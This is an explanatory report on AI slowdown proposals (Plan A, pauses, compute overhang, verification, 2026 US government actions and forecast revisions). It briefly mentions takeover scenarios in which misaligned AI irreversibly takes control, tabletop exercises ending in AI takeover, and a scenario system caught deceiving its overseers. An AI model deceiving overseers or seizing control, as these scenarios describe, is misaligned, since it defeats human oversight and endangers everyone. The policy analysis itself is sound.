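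For the long run, the AI Futures Project prefers a rule that limits risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a threshold such as 1% a month. In the group's example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), and there is a 75% chance that it irreversibly takes over. Regulation reduces that chance to around 40% while the US stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, 40% works out to roughly 1% a month for each.

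A risk limit has no fixed effect on the date. It allows a company to go faster if it finds a safe way to, and could stop the company entirely if the assessors don't trust its methods. The limit adds delay where it is most useful, but it relies on risk estimates that nobody yet knows how to make reliably.

### Pauses and the overhang

The simplest measure is a complete pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The AI Futures Project regards this pause as a stopgap and would enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could still stockpile training data just before the pause, and people could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

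A pause usually delays AI by less than its own length. Suppose a government bans frontier training for 12 months but research continues at half speed. When the ban ends, companies have six months' worth of new ideas waiting, and they can use all of them in their next training run. They end up about six months behind where they would have been, not twelve. In general,

net delay = length of pause × (1 − speed of research during the pause)

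where a speed of 1 is the normal pace. If research continued at 80% of its normal speed, the year-long pause would gain only about two and a half months. At 10% it would gain almost eleven.

Even the six-month delay could shrink, because chip factories keep working during a pause. At OpenAI's past rate of growth, a company's total number of chips would almost double in six months. A company whose software is six months behind schedule would therefore have about twice the research compute it would normally have at that stage. In Greenblatt's model, this makes progress 1.24 times as fast. If that speed lasted, the next 12 months' worth of progress would take under ten months, and the net delay would fall to less than four months. The advantage would fade as the company caught up, so the net delay would be somewhat longer than this estimate.

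Researchers call the stored-up progress an overhang. It consists of ideas that companies have found but not used, and chips they have bought but could not use for training. The larger the overhang, the less the pause delays the date and the faster progress is once the pause ends.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a long slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In its scenario, the US and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The ten-year delay is how long the governments in the story choose to take, not the output of a model.

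In the plan, the two countries declare where their AI chips are and let each other inspect the data centers. They ban rapid intelligence explosions and jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities. Companies must publish their research, including their training methods, but customers' conversations stay private. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause AI capabilities at about the level of the best human experts and use AI of that level to work out how to build superintelligence safely. If they still don't know how by 2040, the pause continues.

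According to 80,000 Hours, even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario grows about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs a few years later.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan but is not a co-author, gives two reasons why it doesn't last longer. International agreements tend to break down. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the US–Russian treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades. Hardware and algorithms also keep improving, so at some point a small group could train dangerous AI on equipment that no inspector would notice.

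### How large would Plan A's overhang be?

Plan A restricts software progress but lets the countries keep building data centers. Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique, compares adding chips during the slowdown to piling up dry tinder while holding back a fire. The table shows his estimates of what would happen if the deal broke down. He uses the rule of thumb that ten times the compute gives five times the speed.

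| Year the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for a year-long explosion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2033 | About 100x | 25x | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000x | About 600x | A day or less |

The figure for 2040 is probably too extreme. It extends the rule of thumb over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but Greenblatt doesn't trust his similar formula beyond a 30-fold increase. It also leaves out any minimum time for each round of improvement, which extra chips can't shorten. In Kokotajlo's own milder but still alarming illustration, countries that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

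How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have been a disaster anyway, a faster one is hardly worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a software-driven explosion, the chips built during the slowdown could cause the explosion that the slowdown was meant to prevent.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction." If the deal fails, each country destroys the data centers the other has built since the deal began. New chips would stop working without regular codes from the rival country. The US might also build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's with less risk of starting a world war.

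Davidson doubts that a country would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. Here, a country that punished a violation would lose its own data centers, so fear of retaliation would discourage it from punishing the violator. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because it would fall further behind the US. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the US has 35%, but after the destruction countries would rely on older chips in storage, of which China has 8% and the US 80%.

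Kokotajlo replies that countries should lose a lot by destroying data centers, so that they do it only to stop something they fear even more. If they aren't afraid enough to do it, the danger is probably smaller, and everyone has had several extra years to prepare. This reply is fair if the alternative is no deal, but it depends on governments judging the danger correctly. Kokotajlo calls bad judgment by regulators the plan's biggest risk.

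The AI Futures Project has tested Plan A in about ten tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies. These generally went better than exercises without a deal, but a few went badly. In one, the players restricted compute heavily without requiring transparency, and made little progress on safety over several years. A new US administration then removed the limits, AI quickly became superintelligent, and misaligned systems took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice. The exercises can't measure how likely such an outcome is, but they show how a slowdown could last for years without leaving anyone better prepared.

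Davidson would start by banning new data centers and chip factories while allowing slow software progress. If the deal then failed, companies would need years to build the missing chips. It would also be easier to switch from this plan to Plan A than the reverse, since nobody would want to destroy valuable data centers. Kokotajlo considers this a very reasonable alternative, but he points out that an algorithm, unlike a chip, can't be destroyed once it exists. Extra chips would also make it practical to use safer designs that need, for example, ten times as much compute.

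### A shorter slowdown and an open-ended one

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a much more modest slowdown than Plan A. In it, OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced system is deceiving people, and a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to pause its use. The company then shuts the system down and builds a series of safer ones whose reasoning people can read, while the US government uses emergency powers to put roughly half of the world's AI compute under the project's control.

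This slowdown delays superintelligence by only months, so it still arrives in 2028. It begins in the middle of takeoff, applies to one project and leaves that project with more chips than before, which offsets some of the lost time. The treaty with China comes only in 2028, whereas in Plan A the agreement comes first and allows both countries to wait.

Other proposals would go further than Plan A. In November 2025, a different group published a draft treaty that would hold off superintelligence until developers could build it safely. The treaty sets no target date, so the delay could last a few years or indefinitely. The group accepts that the treaty would mean giving up some useful AI, ending the US lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets, but considers racing toward superintelligence more dangerous.

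Kokotajlo objects to a complete shutdown partly because he expects it to break down eventually, as he does very long pauses in general. A secret project could also overtake countries that had stopped all progress, while countries under Plan A could speed up enough to stay ahead. Axios reports that the Plan A researchers believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. Kokotajlo says he might change his mind if a shutdown proved more politically feasible and more stable.

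### Developers outside the rules

If only the US slows down, Chinese companies can catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need around a year to close it if the US stopped. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms, so they would slow down too.

The world's best AI would then stop improving for about a year, delaying an intelligence explosion by about as long. If China took the lead but progressed more slowly because it had fewer chips, the delay would be somewhat longer. The AI Futures Project therefore expects a domestic slowdown to delay the explosion by at most a year or so, and an international one to delay it by years or even decades. The US could also speed up again once China got close, which would limit both the danger and the delay.

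Theft complicates the comparison. The group thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined government, so China might steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built one. Slowing down could then leave the US with a larger lead when it matters most, but only if the companies use the time to improve their security. Plan A would also reduce the American lead, because it makes all the algorithms public and lets China build up its compute. Davidson worries that China would be in a much stronger position than today if the deal collapsed.

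A secret project is a problem even under a treaty. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the high power use of large data centers. By the group's rule of thumb, if a country hid the other 1.5%, an intelligence explosion using only those chips would take about 19 times as long as one using all existing chips. If it would take a year with all the chips, it would take almost two decades in secret, which fits the group's own estimate of more than a decade.

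Kokotajlo concludes from this that anyone who thinks a secret project could build superintelligence in two years should expect the leading companies, which have far more chips, to do it within a few months. By this reasoning, the possibility of cheating is a reason to worry about slowdowns but a stronger reason to worry about having none. The argument assumes that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on compute. A secret project that found or stole a far more efficient method could be much more dangerous than one would expect from its share of the chips.

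### Verifying a slowdown

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties would be enough to enforce a slowdown within one country. A reader objected that METR, the best example of an outsider working inside a company, was at Anthropic only because Anthropic allowed it. A company could withdraw its permission as soon as an audit threatened to delay a training run. AI auditors would need a legal right of access, like the one bank examiners have.

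Verification between rival governments has to work even if they try to cheat. Alexander says the necessary monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the US start preparing verification measures with China through their existing AI talks.

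The monitoring also has to be fast. If a large overhang allowed an explosion within two weeks, the whole explosion could happen between monthly inspections. This is one reason Kokotajlo wants companies to publish records of their research as it happens, so that competitors and foreign governments can check them too. Davidson points out that a government planning to cheat could have millions of expert-level AI systems look for weaknesses in the monitoring, and even a few days' delay in detection could be too long.

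### Abuse of the powers

Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules for slowing AI could let a government hold back every company except a favored one. The AI Futures Project thinks this is less likely with compute limits, which apply to all frontier companies equally and are fairly easy to check. The project prefers a limit on risk, which is easier to abuse because an assessor must judge who may continue, and nobody can prove that the judgment was biased.

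Kokotajlo argues that Plan A would make a dictatorship less likely overall. In an intelligence explosion, a company or government six months ahead could gain an overwhelming advantage. At a slower pace, competitors can catch up, and published training methods make it harder to give AI systems secret loyalties. For a domestic slowdown, he suggests that the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress could oversee the president's decisions.

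These safeguards might not be enough. In one of the Plan A exercises, developers made AI safe, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. Transparency lets people see that someone is abusing power, but doesn't give them the means to stop it.

### The cost of waiting

Chan and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion could bring forward cures and other benefits by years or decades. A slowdown postpones those benefits, and some people would die of diseases that AI could have cured in time. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

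Plan A would avoid much of this loss by allowing widespread use of expert-level AI before superintelligence. Alexander suggests that it might produce a cure for cancer by 2035, sooner than many opponents of a slowdown expect one. For someone who expects a safe intelligence explosion in 2028, though, the plan could still delay the cure by several years. A pause on all frontier training would cause a greater loss, because it would hold back useful systems along with dangerous ones.

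Whether the delay is worth it therefore depends mostly on how dangerous faster development would be. In the AI Futures Project's example, slowing down lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 35 percentage points, which would justify giving up a great deal. For someone who puts the risk at 2% without a slowdown, the same rules could lower it by at most 2 points, while delaying AI's benefits just as long.

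## How likely governments are to enforce a slowdown

None of the main AI laws in the US and the EU limits how fast a company may make its models more capable. But a government can restrict AI without passing a new law. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models within hours. So far, the US has used this kind of power only to control who may use a finished model. To delay an intelligence explosion by much, a government would have to restrict research inside the companies.

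### What existing AI laws can do

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds third-party audits (Mowshowitz, *AI #170*), which start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The EU's AI Act gives officials more power (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

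| Law | In force | Main powers or duties | Can it limit the pace of development? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | No, mainly disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No, disclosure only |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No, disclosure and audits |
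| EU AI Act | Powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers | Only indirectly, through the product |

The state laws could still make a slowdown more likely by giving officials better information. A reader of the AI Futures Project points out that SB 53 also requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from models that companies use internally, where an intelligence explosion would start. But the first Illinois audits would come after 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

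The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic, whose revenue had passed an annual rate of $10 billion by April, would earn that in less than an hour. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of global turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. Companies would pay these fines for breaking their duties under the laws, not for progressing too quickly.

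The EU's power to keep a model off the market matters more, because losing European customers would leave a company with less money for chips. However, the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company in California that couldn't sell a model in Europe could therefore still use it to build the model's successor.

### How the US held back models in June 2026

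On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their hacking abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of the development or release of new models.

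Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that the administration had earlier considered a 90-day review. It adds that the voluntary process may be nearly mandatory in practice, since companies that stay out could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. This was the first time the US had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

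The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule normally requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

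The letter followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that weaker public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter anyway, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days without it. At that point, only some US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5.

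OpenAI restricted access to a model without any such letter. On June 26, it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, at the administration's request, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which organizations could use the latest frontier models, according to two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

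These measures probably did little to slow research. The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees could have had the most effect, because it applied inside the company. If half of the researchers had lost a 2x uplift for all 19 days, total research labor would have fallen by a quarter. By Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would then have been about 10% slower, a loss of about two days. The true loss was probably smaller, because these researchers could still use older models.

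### Could the president order a slowdown?

The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already make American companies pace their development, with almost no preparation. One reader objected that no law gives any agency this authority. Congress has never passed a law on how companies divide their computing power or how capable their models may be, so the president would have to interpret an older law broadly.

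Two existing US laws might be used to enforce a slowdown. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, but the Supreme Court recently ruled 6–3 that it does not authorize peacetime tariffs, citing as evidence that no earlier president had used the law this way. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct companies' production, but Congress wrote it to increase factory output, so using it to reduce the output of data centers would reverse its purpose.

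Export controls have similar problems. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal basis of the June letter as "novel and uncertain". The rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who sends a question to Fable 5 never sees the model's code or weights (the numbers that make up the model). The Commerce Department also cited a rule about military intelligence users in some countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. A company challenged the order in court on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

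Even if courts accepted the June letter, export law would be a poor basis for a compute cap, since a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing. The government could slow a company by barring its foreign researchers from its models, but Rozenshtein warns that this would make it very difficult for American companies to attract the foreign talent they depend on. Such a control would be a crude way to slow AI development, and much of the talent might move to competitors abroad.

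Another reader replied that the government already stops releases it considers dangerous and would stop an uncontrollable weapon even without a suitable law. In June, Anthropic complied within hours and OpenAI complied with a request, which supports part of this argument. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

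The legal objections therefore make a long slowdown by presidential order unlikely, but don't rule out a short one. A company could sue and a judge could suspend the order, but that takes time, and a company whose chief executive has asked for a slowdown might not sue at all. A company's cooperation in June is weak evidence that it would accept a strict cap, because delaying a release by a few weeks costs much less than giving up most of its research compute.

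### Who has asked for a slowdown

Much of the pressure for a slowdown comes from within AI companies. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic argued in June that it should be possible to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of Western AI companies, some of them senior, also signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress.

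Amodei renewed the call in September, asking for an industry-wide slowdown, third-party audits and coordinated international guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked the industry to slow down.

Trump rejected the idea two days later, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). On September 14, he said that all the US needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026) and insisted that he was not downplaying the risk (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026).

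Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

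The lawsuit could make a voluntary slowdown less likely. It could also give executives who want to slow down another reason to ask for regulation, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

Many Americans share the companies' concern. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll from October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. This makes a slowdown politically easier, but it doesn't show that people would accept a particular rule or that they care enough about the issue to base their vote on it.

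On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said that superintelligence "may be too super" and that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI.

These statements make talks more likely, but neither commits a government to slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) explains that the *Qiushi* essay does not call for a slowdown and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail about the guardrails. US officials described only one specific point, that people should stay involved in military decisions, and this would not slow AI research. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully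 self-training".

METR's report on Anthropic led to stronger demands. The AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause, and Paul Christiano called for one that lasts until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz.

Trump's change of tone between September and November suggests that his public statements are a poor guide to what he will do. In June, his administration pulled two models from the market ten days after he signed an order that promised no mandatory licensing. In September, he called the safety concerns a hoax. The administration seems willing to act quickly against a specific security threat but not to adopt general rules. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

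### How long a law or a treaty takes

The same reader who questioned the president's powers estimated that an enforceable US pacing rule would take four to six years. A bill would have to get through several committees and then win 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. An agency would then need money and staff, and would typically spend 12 to 24 months writing the detailed rules. Companies could then sue. If the process started in January 2027, the rule would become enforceable sometime between early 2031 and early 2033.

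Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. Past cases support both readers. The table's last column shows when a similar process would end if it started in January 2027.

| Precedent | Start and end | Duration | If started in January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USA PATRIOT Act | September 11 attacks to signature, 2001 | 45 days | February 2027 |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Enron's bankruptcy to signature, 2001–2002 | 8 months | September 2027 |
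| New START, US–Russian nuclear treaty | First formal talks to entry into force, 2009–2011 | 21 months | October 2028 |
| Dodd–Frank Act | Lehman Brothers' collapse to signature, 2008–2010 | 22 months | November 2028 |
| EU AI Act | First draft to enforcement powers over general-purpose models, 2021–2026 | 5 years 3 months | April 2032 |
| INF Treaty, US–Soviet nuclear treaty | First talks to entry into force, 1981–1988 | 6.5 years | Mid-2033 |
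| Volcker Rule, part of Dodd–Frank | Lehman Brothers' collapse to compliance deadline, 2008–2015 | 6 years 10 months | November 2033 |

The forecasts put the main milestones between 2027 and 2030, though skeptics expect them later. A law would pass before the end of 2027 only if it moved as fast as the two fastest precedents, both of which followed a shock that the whole country had seen. A treaty or a major statute could arrive in late 2028 if everything went well. Rules that took as long as the EU's would come too late for an intelligence explosion this decade.

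Enforcement can also begin years after a law passes. Dodd–Frank took less than two years to pass, but banks did not have to comply with its Volcker Rule, which restricts their trading with their own money, until five years later. Congress could shorten this delay by writing a simple limit into the law itself, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, but companies would still make progress while Congress debated.

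New START is an optimistic comparison for an AI treaty. American and Russian officials had decades of practice at counting and inspecting each other's missiles, and the treaty replaced one that had worked. The US and China have no such arrangement for data centers, and preparing the monitoring equipment alone would take one to two years, according to Scott Alexander. The INF Treaty, which introduced a kind of on-site inspection the superpowers had not agreed to before, took more than three times as long as New START, partly because the Soviet Union walked out of the talks for over a year.

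The table also leaves out all the bills and treaties that failed, so it shows how long successful ones took but can't be used to estimate the odds of success. In June, Transformer described the Obernolte–Trahan AI Act, a federal bill, as the best AI bill yet but doubted it would get far. Axios lists a gridlocked Congress among the obstacles to the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown. Kokotajlo told Axios it is good to recommend the right policy even if the audience probably won't listen.

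The slow precedents matter less if governments save time by preparing well now. A finished draft bill could pass soon after a serious incident, when opposition is weakest, and officials could start building the monitoring equipment before any treaty exists.

### Published probabilities of a slowdown

Published forecasts are of limited help because they are mostly old and ask about slightly different events. The most relevant is from the Swift Centre panel, which Oscar reported in a title as a "19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI" (Top-Expert-Dominating AI). Two other sources are *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a page that lists prediction-market questions. The table also includes a Metaculus question about companies, *Will OpenAI, Google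 DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024).

| Event | Probability | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI" | 19% | Late 2026 | Swift Centre panel |
| US and China sign "any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" before 2030 | 26% | August 2025 | 2 |
| The same, before 2035 | 40% | August 2025 | 2 |
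| The same, before 2040 | 50% | August 2025 | 2 |
| "An international pause on large AI training runs" in effect on January 1, 2028 | 5% | February 2025 | Not stated |
| One of three companies pauses "all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons" before 2026 | 2.5% | June 2025 | 85 |

Of these figures, the Swift Centre's comes closest to the probability that a government will enforce a slowdown, and it is the only one that takes account of the events of 2026. But it is for deliberate pacing, which includes voluntary measures by companies, so the probability for governments alone should be lower.

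The treaty question is too broad, because a treaty that only monitored AI would count without slowing development. The 26% is also weak evidence because it comes from only two forecasters. Another Metaculus question asked how likely a US–China AI treaty would be if the US banned TikTok or forced its sale. Its 11 forecasters gave a 1% chance, and no treaty followed.

The 5% estimate for an international pause is probably too low now. Since it was published, a government has pulled a frontier model from the market for the first time, and the heads of three leading companies have asked the industry to slow down. The estimate also covers only an international pause, which is one of the hardest types of slowdown to arrange. It excludes, for example, a cap that the US might impose on its own companies.

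### How much weight to give a slowdown

An overall forecast needs the probability that a government enforces a slowdown in time, and that the slowdown is strict enough to matter. Suppose that means delaying a milestone by at least three months. In 2027, only emergency action seems fast enough, so the probability can be split into three guesses:

- a 30% chance that an incident or a secret finding alarms the US government enough to act
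- a 30% chance that it then restricts training or internal research, and not just the release of models as in June
- a 50% chance that the restriction is strict enough, and survives long enough, to cause a three-month delay

Multiplying these gives 4.5%. In later years, Congress and negotiators would have had time to act, but the initial alarm might have faded. If the probability is 5% in each of the next three years, the total by the end of 2030 is about 18%. These guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The total may be somewhat high, because it is close to the Swift Centre's 19%, which also covers voluntary pacing.

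A 4.5% chance of a slowdown changes near-term forecasts only slightly. If a forecaster gives a 55% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 assuming nobody slows AI down, including the chance of a slowdown would lower the overall probability only to about 53%, even if a slowdown made a SAR by then impossible.

The effect on later dates is larger. Suppose the probability of reaching a milestone without a slowdown is 45% by the end of 2028, 60% by the end of 2029 and 70% by the end of 2030. The median is around May 2029. If there is an 18% chance of a slowdown that postpones the milestone beyond 2030, the overall median moves to early 2030, about nine months later. Most slowdowns would delay it by less, so nine months is close to the most an 18% chance could add in this example.

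For now, disagreements about AI affect the forecasts much more than disagreements about politics. Erdil's median for full automation is more than a decade later than the AI Futures Project's dates for a SAR, and no plausible probability of a slowdown would close that gap. However, the calculation assumes that slowdowns are equally likely whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, which may not be true.

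The weight given to a government-enforced slowdown should rise if a government applies an order like the June letter to a company's own use of AI for research, or if the US and China agree to inspect each other's data centers. Further warnings from executives should change it less, since their September appeals did not persuade the president.

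## How the forecasts have been revised and reported

The AI Futures Project has changed its published forecasts several times since *AI 2027*. The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and they are now close to 2027 again. In the table, K stands for Kokotajlo and L for Lifland, and single dates are medians.

| Published | Full automation of coding | SAR | TED-AI or "AGI" | Main reason for the change |
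| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | L 2030 | – | K 2028, L 2031 | – |
| November 2025 | – | – | K around 2030, L 2035 | Events slower than the scenario (K), early results from a new model (L) |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | K late 2029, L 2032 | – | K December 2030, L January 2035 | The new model assumes that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding |
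| April 2026 | K mid-2028, L mid-2030 | – | About 1.5 years earlier for both | Faster growth in task length, more useful coding agents |
| August 2026 | K November 2027, L January 2030 | K end of 2028 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | – | Probably in 2027 (all forecasters) | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The April 2025 coding date is for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than an Automated Coder (AC). The last two rows assume no slowdown, but the group had not settled whether to assume that for the earlier rows.

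### Why the dates moved

When *AI 2027* came out, the year in its title was already earlier than its authors' median forecasts. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly "80th percentile fast", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

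AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, collects the group's old forecasts. Kokotajlo said he moved to 2028 because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him that AI would need extra time to get from good benchmark scores to real work, and because gains from pretraining seemed to be slowing. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 after correcting mistakes in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow developers down.

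The April 2026 revision is the easiest to trace to its inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. In January his AC date was almost four years away, so this change alone would bring it about a year closer if the doubling time stayed constant. He also lowered the time horizon required for an AC from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Together, the two changes account for roughly the whole move from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would be automated even sooner.

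Lifland and colleagues described their August dates as only slightly earlier than before. But Kokotajlo's AC median moved about seven months earlier, and because the milestone had been less than two years away, this cut the remaining wait by about a third.

The forecasts changed more in November, especially Lifland's. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has to pass the test for an AC, so Lifland's SAR median in August could not have been earlier than the AC median of January 2030. In November, Lifland expected a SAR in 2027, at least two years earlier than in August. Kokotajlo's forecast moved by at least one year.

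Before November, new evidence changed how far along both forecasters thought AI was, but it didn't change what they disagreed about, and their forecasts barely converged. Their AC medians were more than two years apart in January, two years in April and slightly more than two in August. When a reader pointed out that they weren't converging, one of the forecasters called this "somewhat concerning" and another agreed that they should discuss it more.

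### Metaculus and other forecasters

The Metaculus community's forecast date for the first "truly general AI" moved much earlier between 2021 and 2023, then changed little. On the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns about superintelligence, the page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the date as 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. A copy of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki stored in April 2026 shows August 2032, only about a year earlier than the 2023 forecast, with about 1,800 forecasters. That copy predates METR's report on Anthropic.

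The size of the earlier fall depends on which days one compares. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in July 2023 that the forecast date had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year. That is a fall of more than 25 years, whereas the website's figures for 2022 and 2023 are only four years apart.

The Metaculus date is also hard to compare with the AI Futures Project's. The system in the Metaculus question must have robotic skills, such as assembling a car from instructions, which a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) does not need. Someone must also announce it publicly. Metaculus forecasters are predicting when the system will actually appear, so they should allow for slowdowns.

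A community forecast can change because different people take part, even if nobody changes their mind. To avoid this, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individuals who made at least two forecasts. Most moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

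These patterns are approximate because the forecasters defined AGI differently from one another, sometimes changed their own definitions between forecasts, and didn't always give uncertainty ranges, so the post's author had to guess some of them. Still, the AI Futures Project's reversals were clearly not unusual.

### How AI 2027 was graded

The scenario made enough specific predictions for its authors to check them against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by estimating a pace for each one. A pace of 1x means events are on schedule, and 0.5x means they are moving at half the predicted speed.

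| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks AI can complete | Depends on which curve one uses | 0.66x or 1.04x the predicted pace |

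The two results in the last row come from the same data. The group originally published a graph with an error, and AI progressed at 0.66x the pace of its curve. AI progress was slightly ahead of a corrected curve from the same model.

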